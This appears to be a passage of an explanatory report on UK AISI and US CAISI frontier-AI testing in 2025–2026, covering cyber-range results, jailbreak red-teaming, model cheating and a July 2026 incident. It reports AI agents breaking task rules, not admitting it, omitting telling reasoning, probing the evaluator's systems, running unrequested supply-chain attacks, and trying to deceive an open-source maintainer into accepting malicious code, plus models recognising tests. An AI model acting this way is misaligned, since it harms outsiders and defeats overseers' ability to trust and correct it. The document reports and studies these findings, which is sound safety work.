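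GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A dozen runs are enough to show a difference this large. For 12 successes out of 12, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 74% to 100%.

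The models also worked differently from their predecessors. AISI observed them forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test those hypotheses, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen these behaviours on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

A misconfigured router in the range let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to be unreachable at the start, which made the task easier than intended. The result therefore doesn't mean that either model broke in from outside. AISI plans to isolate the network better and to test two starting positions, one outside and one inside.

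Other conditions helped the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and, for technical reasons, a Windows feature that protects login details. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. No security team was watching, so a model could take its time. Help Net Security also lists differences from real companies that could make an attack easier or harder. The network was small, had no real users and kept everything on its own premises, while most companies now rely on cloud services. AISI thinks better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

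Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

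AISI ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access. In an earlier exercise where AISI deliberately allowed it, agents acted against real people and organisations without authorisation.

### Biology, persuasion and safeguards

AISI first tested models in chemistry and biology with question sets, and compared their results with those of experts who had PhDs or equivalent experience. The questions were hard enough that the experts scored only 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best models had far surpassed the experts in biology and were catching up fast in chemistry. A PhD researcher can offer more than knowledge in the lab, so AISI also tests whether models can write experimental protocols and work out why an experiment failed.

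By autumn 2026, AISI's work also covered specialised biological AI. In one project, it tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools offers less protection than their developers hope. In another, it examined whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes open-weight protein models safer. AISI found that this filtering worked and was selective, but that someone might be able to restore the lost capability with further training.

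The institute studies persuasion through experiments with large numbers of people, and published one such study in *Science* in December 2025. These experiments measure how the model affects the people who talk to it, so AISI can't easily rerun them in the week before a release, the way it can rerun a set of automated questions.

The best-known figure on safeguards is a 40-fold increase in the time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The release also acknowledges that AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and that protection varies between companies. A few hours'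 work would not stop a determined attacker. In February 2026 AISI also introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the time human testers need is not a complete measure of how secure a model is.

AISI also tests what models do without being asked. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI gave it security work in a simulation, with the software that blocks dangerous cyber activity switched off. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model completed a software supply chain attack outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

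### Following models after release

AISI's main public overview is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025. It draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, according to AISI, and makes no policy recommendations. The report tracks changes across models, which an evaluation of a single model can't show. For example, the success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier.

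The government plans to publish the report regularly, but some of its figures go out of date quickly. In December 2025, DSIT announced a doubling time of roughly eight months for some cyber tasks. That figure was out of date by February, when AISI made its faster estimate.

Monitoring after release matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Their developers also can't ban users or watch for misuse on private computers, and anyone with the parameters can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse. AISI therefore measures how long open-weight models take to reach the level of the best closed ones. It matches an open-weight model with a closed model that has similar results and counts the months between their releases.

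GLM-5.2, released in June, was the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested on cyber tasks as of summer 2026. On short tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges it was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

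The shorter lag fits the best open-weight model better than it fits the group. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. AISI considers the comparison on ranges weaker evidence because AISI has few of them. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

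Lower prices narrow the difference further. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full run on a range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker using DeepSeek's model could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of success, but they make up for much of the unreliability of a model that succeeds occasionally.

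The lag was also measured against closed models released before Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that this lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump of April 2026. Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a first indication in July. The British and American institutes tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Moonshot planned to release the parameters by 27 July.

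In the assessment, as updated in August, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, with 6 and 7 completions in ten attempts. Kimi K3's average was close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, which was released five months before it. This fits the earlier estimate of the lag. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

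In December, Haigh cited AISI's reporting that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 6 months, and expected open-weight models to reach skills comparable to those of the Astra models during 2027. That lag leaves defenders a few months in which only closed models, with safeguards and account checks, have such skills.

### What developers changed

AISI has no regulatory powers, so it can only show a company a problem. This works best with safeguards, because a successful jailbreak gives engineers something specific to fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists joint testing of safeguards against biological misuse among the collaborations that the company says improved security. Its most detailed example comes from the American centre, which found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. OpenAI has an interest in presenting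 such cooperation as a success, but a company cannot easily dismiss a vulnerability that outsiders can demonstrate.

It is much less clear whether companies have changed anything because of a capability result. AISI's April post on Mythos Preview mentions no change by Anthropic and ends with advice to organisations that might be attacked. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for two weeks when the Zero Energy results appeared. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version. It said the product had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and additional security checks for anyone seeking wider access. The reply leaves open whether AISI's findings had anything to do with those precautions.

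Capability results have a clearer route to officials and defenders. AISI shared the Zero Energy findings with the Prime Minister before publication. Alongside the findings, the NCSC advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Haigh admitted that none of these defensive measures were new, but said they had become more urgent.

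## When the tested models cheat or act outside the test

In July 2026, AISI published a study in which every model it had checked sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tasks, so some scores might have come from cheating. A week later, AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people on the open internet, which meant that testing could endanger outsiders.

### How often the models cheated

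AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its rules, to take a shortcut to the goal. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. The tasks require hacking, so hacking counts as cheating only when it goes beyond the limits the evaluators set. A model that finds the flag this way returns the right answer without showing the skill the task was meant to measure.

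AISI studied five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five tried to cheat without being prompted to. The rates in the table come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The counts are based on 475 runs per model, the figure given in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating (of 475) | Rate |
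|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

To get these figures, AISI had a language model read the full record of each run and flag any cheating. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases. This is reasonable as long as missed cases outnumber the remaining false alarms.

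The rates don't clearly rise or fall with capability. Mythos Preview, one of the strongest cyber models of its time, cheated least, and the newest OpenAI model had a rate between those of the other two. AISI concludes that a model's training, including the part meant to make it behave as intended, matters a good deal, as well as its raw ability. The difference between the two companies fits that explanation. OpenAI's models tried to cheat in 181 of 1,425 runs (12.7%) and Anthropic's in 80 of 950 (8.4%). If the runs were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. But two companies are too few to establish a cause, and the gaps between neighbouring models in the table are too small to rank them.

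AISI also looked for easier ways to catch cheating. It asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working, was not a reliable way to detect cheating either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model controls how much it writes. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning contained no sign of an unauthorised action. AISI couldn't make the same check on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it didn't have full access to their reasoning, which outside testers depend on the developer to provide.

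### What cheating does to a score

The effect on a result depends on how evaluators count the runs in which a model cheated. Suppose a model makes N runs, cheats in K of them and honestly solves the task in H of the rest. Evaluators can count the cheated runs as failures, leave them out or count them as successes:

- as failures: H / N
- left out: H / (N − K)
- as successes: (H + K) / N

GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of its 475 runs. Suppose, for illustration, that it solved half of the other 408, or 204. Its score would be 42.9% if the runs with cheating counted as failures, 50% if they were excluded and 57.1% if they counted as successes. The gap between the highest and lowest scores always equals the cheating rate, which is the share of runs with cheating. Cheating could distort the score by at most this much, because AISI counted attempts to cheat and some of those will have failed.

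Counting cheated runs as failures is the safest choice for a test meant to give a lower bound on capability. It may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving the runs out assumes that they were otherwise like the rest. If models cheat more on tasks they can't solve, leaving those runs out removes more of the hard tasks than the easy ones and inflates the score.

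How evaluators count cheated runs matters even more for time horizons, because these depend on the task length at which the success rate crosses a threshold. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs at every task length. If evaluators counted those runs as failures, the model would have to solve 91.5% of its honest runs to reach an 80% success rate. If they counted them as successes, it would need to solve only 77.1%, so the same honest work would earn it a longer 80% horizon. AISI warns that in the worst case cheating can invalidate a result, and says that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

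AISI says its staff manually review transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in any result it has reported. This makes it less likely that cheating inflated the results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but it doesn't rule out cheating that nobody noticed.

A single attempt on one of AISI's ranges can use 100 million tokens, far more than anyone could read, so reviewers need software to find the passages worth reading. In 2026 AISI released an open-source tool for this, called Transect. Checking still takes time, and AISI expects that evaluators under pressure to keep up with faster model releases may struggle to do all the verification that a high-confidence result requires.

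AISI misconfigured one task in the study, so that no model could solve it. One model tried so persistently to reach AISI's own evaluation systems that it set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### The incident of July 2026

The more serious case came to light on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared an existing cyber range with a new one. Seven models made 122 runs in the exercise. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

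AISI then reviewed all 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). AISI recorded no such action in the 44 runs by the other five models.

Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind. Because the runs weren't independent, 21% isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that Mythos 5 will do this elsewhere. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

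In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. It also admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being vigilant, because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

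The agents were pursuing the task AISI had set and used internet access it had given them, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the task's intended scope. Faulty prompts can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

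AISI also blames its own decisions. Open internet access had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and AISI didn't reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone either, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. General network monitoring caught the problem after three days, but AISI had no system for monitoring the test itself as it ran.

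### The pause and the three changes

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and published its account in August. It also notified the platform and the users that the agents had contacted, and planned an independent review by METR. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work that week. The NCSC had helped with the repairs. AISI had made three changes:

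- It now controls internet access more tightly. Staff have to justify giving an agent access, where previously they could grant it by default.
- It monitors evaluations in real time, so that it can flag or block an action outside the task as it happens.
- It has reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments, on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. This includes more checks that the intended route to a solution works.

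Tighter internet controls can make test results less accurate. AISI had allowed internet access to find out what a capable attacker could do with the model. An agent that can't download the tools such an attacker would use may score lower, widening the gap between the test result and what the model can really do. AISI wants to keep the tests realistic while limiting the danger, and this will get harder as models become more capable.

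Real-time monitoring has a different weakness. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's pre-deployment tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

AISI lost control of agents in 2026, and Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. On 16 October NIST and two US security agencies responded with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, summarised in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies tell evaluators to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a test's set-up. They also recommend assessing the risks before each evaluation and starting it only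 once the organisation's leaders are satisfied.

Australia's government followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*, which warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises evaluators to also limit what an agent is permitted to do and rehearse an emergency shutdown. On that advice, telling AISI's agents to leave outsiders alone would not have been enough. OpenAI went further in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), concluding that frontier models should have no live internet access during training.

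Security problems can also come from people. An outside evaluator may have access to an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, which a hostile state would also want. Deeper access makes evaluations more informative, but it also makes the evaluator a more attractive target. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) examined this risk in a project that Google supported. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, access varies greatly between countries and companies, and there is no common framework or even vocabulary for it.

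### When a model recognises a test

AISI had mixed evidence and couldn't establish when the agents in the July incident understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. An agent that knowingly deceived a real person might do so again outside a test. If it instead thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, it may be less dangerous in ordinary use than its behaviour suggests, although the maintainer faced the same risk either way.

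Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters less in tests of capability than in tests of behaviour. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, whether or not it knew about the test, although *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. Awareness makes a capability result unreliable mainly if the model deliberately underperforms.

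Tests of behaviour have no comparable floor. Evaluators watch what a model does in a test in order to predict what it will do in use, and the prediction works only if the model behaves alike in both. Suppose a model acts harmfully in a share r of real situations. In a share a of test runs it recognises the test and behaves perfectly, and in the other runs it acts as it would in use. Evaluators will then observe a rate of

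(1 − a) × r.

If a model behaves harmfully in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does, its behaviour in tests will look safer than it is. If it recognises 80% of the tests, testers will see harmful behaviour in only 2% of runs, a fifth of the true rate.

A clean record is also less reassuring if the model can tell when it is being tested. If a model does nothing harmful in 100 independent runs, evaluators can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3%. But if it recognised 90 of those runs as tests, only ten were informative, and the limit rises to 26%. Evaluators can't correct for this unless they know what share of the runs the model recognised, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model would recognise those as well.

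Tests can also overstate the risk, because a model that believes it is in a game may do things that it would refuse to do to real people. For example, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, all in a simulation. The figure supports a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol if both models were about equally likely to realize they were in a simulation. It is weaker evidence of how often GPT-6 Astra would attack someone's real software.

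AISI has found that an AI agent can learn a lot about its operators from a test environment. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, staff placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. AISI reported that, despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. This doesn't establish that models have worked out where they are during real evaluations, or that they behave differently when they do. But a model that looks for clues may find them, so evaluators can't assume that it doesn't know where it is.

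In September 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests during training and set thresholds for blocking, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Setting such a threshold requires a reliable way to detect this awareness, and the cheating study found that models' written reasoning is incomplete evidence of it. AISI's repairs after the July incident could make models more likely to recognise a test, because a network with no route to the outside world, though safer, looks less like a real company's network.

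### Priorities for closing the gaps

AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on 12 October, three weeks after the Prime Minister promised that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable systems. AISI argued that recent progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing models, and that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It therefore wanted to focus on technical practices and controls during development, and to work them out with companies and others so that they could later inform formal standards. AISI said it was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

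AISI's leaders gave more detail in a letter to the Prime Minister, published on 30 November. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI planned to present draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of frontier models, transparency about automated AI research, and risk management. AISI noted that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and that some of these models may never be released. It warned that if AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do some of the checking. AISI acknowledged that much of its data came from the developers' own assessments and that its forecast of faster progress was uncertain.

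Voluntary standards may be enough for companies that want to follow them, but someone still has to check whether companies do. AISI's leaders pointed out that developers currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often can't verify whether developers keep to their own limits.

### Whether states should run these tests

According to Eastern Eye, critics argued when Britain founded the institute that it could slow innovation or duplicate what companies already did. The objection about speed is fairly weak, because AISI can't approve or ban a model. A company might delay a release to fix something AISI found, but that would be its own decision.

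A more serious concern is that government testing duplicates the work of companies, which employ their own testers and know their models better. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, responds in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework". The cheating study gives his view some support, because AISI ran the same kind of test on two rival companies' models and published cheating rates that neither company had an obvious reason to publicize.

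The July incident raised the new objection that a public body set up to warn of harm from AI could cause harm itself. Ending state testing wouldn't remove that danger, because evaluators had commonly allowed open internet access and disabled filters, as AISI did, and companies had similar accidents. But the danger does mean that a government needs to pay for security staff, isolated networks and live monitoring as well as test writers. Without these safeguards, it may have to stop testing just when new models arrive. AISI's pause lasted through September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

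## The US centre: agreements with five companies, then silence

AISI published an account of its July incident within weeks. The US centre has published very little since June 2026, although five leading companies have agreed to let it test their models before release.

### From safety institute to CAISI

When the US AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023, an executive order by President Biden required companies to share safety data on advanced AI systems with the federal government. President Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025).

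The institute kept its access to models through voluntary agreements with two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It announced the agreements in August 2024, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Within four months, it and AISI had jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the Commerce Department to have the institute study Chinese progress in AI (*House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role*, 23 May 2025).

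Eleven days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation. He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", by which he meant cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that CAISI was also to assess foreign rivals' AI systems, track how widely people adopt them, and look for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. It also had to represent American interests against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

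Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society pointed out in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025) that the new mission left out the old institute's aim of advancing the science of AI safety together with universities and civil society. CAISI's role was instead to be the industry's main contact in government. But she did not blame the new administration for all of this. At a workshop in November 2023, she had asked NIST to consider bias and discrimination in all of the institute's planned working groups. NIST did not adopt her proposal, and the group on society and technology later became one on safety and security.

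FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that the institute's main role was more or less the same after the name change, since it would still evaluate models, make voluntary agreements with companies and help write voluntary standards.

### What the companies agreed to

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing its total to five companies. It had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan.

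According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the government can evaluate models before and after public release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, whereas Lutnick's 2025 list of tasks had mentioned only unclassified evaluations. Classified testing lets evaluators draw on secret knowledge about weapons, but the results are harder to publish.

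NIST's announcement mentions no power to delay or block a release. It presents the benefits as shared information, "voluntary product improvements" and better government understanding of what AI can do. If CAISI found something alarming, the company could still release the model as planned, unless another part of the government intervened.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Few of the results are public. In June 2026, NIST's list of CAISI news included the two joint evaluations of American models from 2024 and two evaluations of models from China's DeepSeek. CAISI was therefore saying little publicly about the newest American models even before it was told to stop.

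Two smaller agreements extended CAISI's work beyond the leading developers. On 27 March 2026 it agreed to do research with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds open-source software for secure computation between organisations. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says the two want to develop ways of testing AI when the model, the data or the test questions have to stay confidential. Such methods would help because developers don't want to hand over a model's parameters and evaluators don't want developers to learn the questions. So far the work is still research, and CAISI does not use these methods routinely.

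The other agreement is with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Under it, CAISI helps evaluate AI during procurement for USAi, the agency's AI platform for government staff. Test results could therefore have some effect on companies' sales, since the government can decline to buy a product even if it can't block it.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: a published evaluation

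NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), released on 1 May, is CAISI's most detailed recent publication, and it covers a model whose developer had no agreement with CAISI. The model is open-weight, so CAISI could run it on hardware it rented. The evaluation compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with three American models on nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
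|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
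| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall score | All five subjects | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

To get the overall score, CAISI borrowed a technique from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has a capability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

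p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When capability and difficulty are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI fits the values of θ and δ that best match the results, then converts capability to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. If one model scores D points more than another, its odds are higher by a factor of

3^(D/200).

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds of solving a task are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6, which leads DeepSeek's model by 199 points, about 75%. DeepSeek's model leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points, slightly less than the combined uncertainty of the two scores (about 54 points if the errors are independent), so the two models may be equally capable.

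CAISI used these scores to compare the best Chinese and American models over time, and concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own technical report had suggested a gap of two months, with results close to those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. NIST gives a margin of error for each model's score but not for the eight-month estimate.

Most of the disagreement comes from three of the nine benchmarks. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 41% and Opus 4.6 56%. The results on the other six support DeepSeek's view, with its model averaging 87.8% and Opus 4.6 87.2%.

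CAISI's weighting also makes those three benchmarks count for more, because each of the five subjects has equal weight however many benchmarks it contains. Among these nine, the single cyber benchmark and the single reasoning benchmark each count for a fifth and PortBench for a tenth, so together the three make up half of the total. (CAISI's full calculation also included older benchmarks, so the exact shares differ.) Equal weights are defensible, because otherwise three mathematics contests would count three times as much as cybersecurity. But other reasonable weights would produce a different lag.

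NIST says that CAISI committed to the overall set of benchmarks beforehand and did not choose them by their results. This matters because an American agency told to watch foreign rivals might be tempted to pick tests that a Chinese model would fail. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own result on GPQA-Diamond, to check that it was running the model properly. AISI's cyber tests also put the model months behind the best closed ones, which supports the general finding.

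The benchmarks themselves are harder to check. PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, is CAISI's own unpublished test. Keeping it secret makes sense because a model may have seen public questions and answers in training, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tasks are fair. CAISI promised fuller descriptions of PortBench and of its statistical method. The cyber score, which is the most relevant to safety, also needs caution because CAISI estimated it from only some of the tasks.

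Tests of AI agents have another weakness. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of a paper on evaluating agents, says in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that, in general, evaluators who check only the final result can miss a serious mistake an agent made on the way. NIST's results for the software and cyber tasks are success rates, so they have this limitation too.

CAISI also compared DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its criteria for similar ability and price. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. In an earlier evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on cost as well as on performance and security.

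The earlier evaluation had also covered censorship, but the evaluation of V4 Pro contains no results on that or on how easily someone could get past the model's safeguards. Only one of its nine benchmarks measures a clearly dangerous skill. The evaluation is a useful comparison of Chinese and American AI, but it provides little evidence of how much harm the model could help someone do.

### Two directors in three months

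CAISI was already losing its leaders when it published these results. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, but he was out within days.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had formally joined CAISI. Unnamed sources told the Daily Signal that he was still going through the formalities of joining when the department picked someone else (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An earlier version of that article said that Burns would leave CAISI. The Associated Press reports that the government hired and then fired him.

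The reason is also uncertain. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time because it had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. The timing makes the Post's explanation plausible, but no official has confirmed it publicly.

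His replacement was Chris Fall, who had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, according to MeriTalk. Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run CAISI as acting head. The department gave no public reason for Fall's departure and said it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. In early November CAISI still had no permanent director.

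### The end of public reports

In June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Their account appeared in a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt was to last while the government put into effect Executive Order 14409, under which companies can voluntarily submit some models for review before release.

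The same sources said that White House officials had told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's list of CAISI news fits that account. In June, its newest entry was the DeepSeek evaluation of 1 May, and it did not include the agreements announced four days later.

Some officials saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over testing. Others were annoyed because they thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national-security memo from the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats, but not CAISI. CAISI kept evaluating models internally. The White House didn't directly address the reported instruction, but a spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together.

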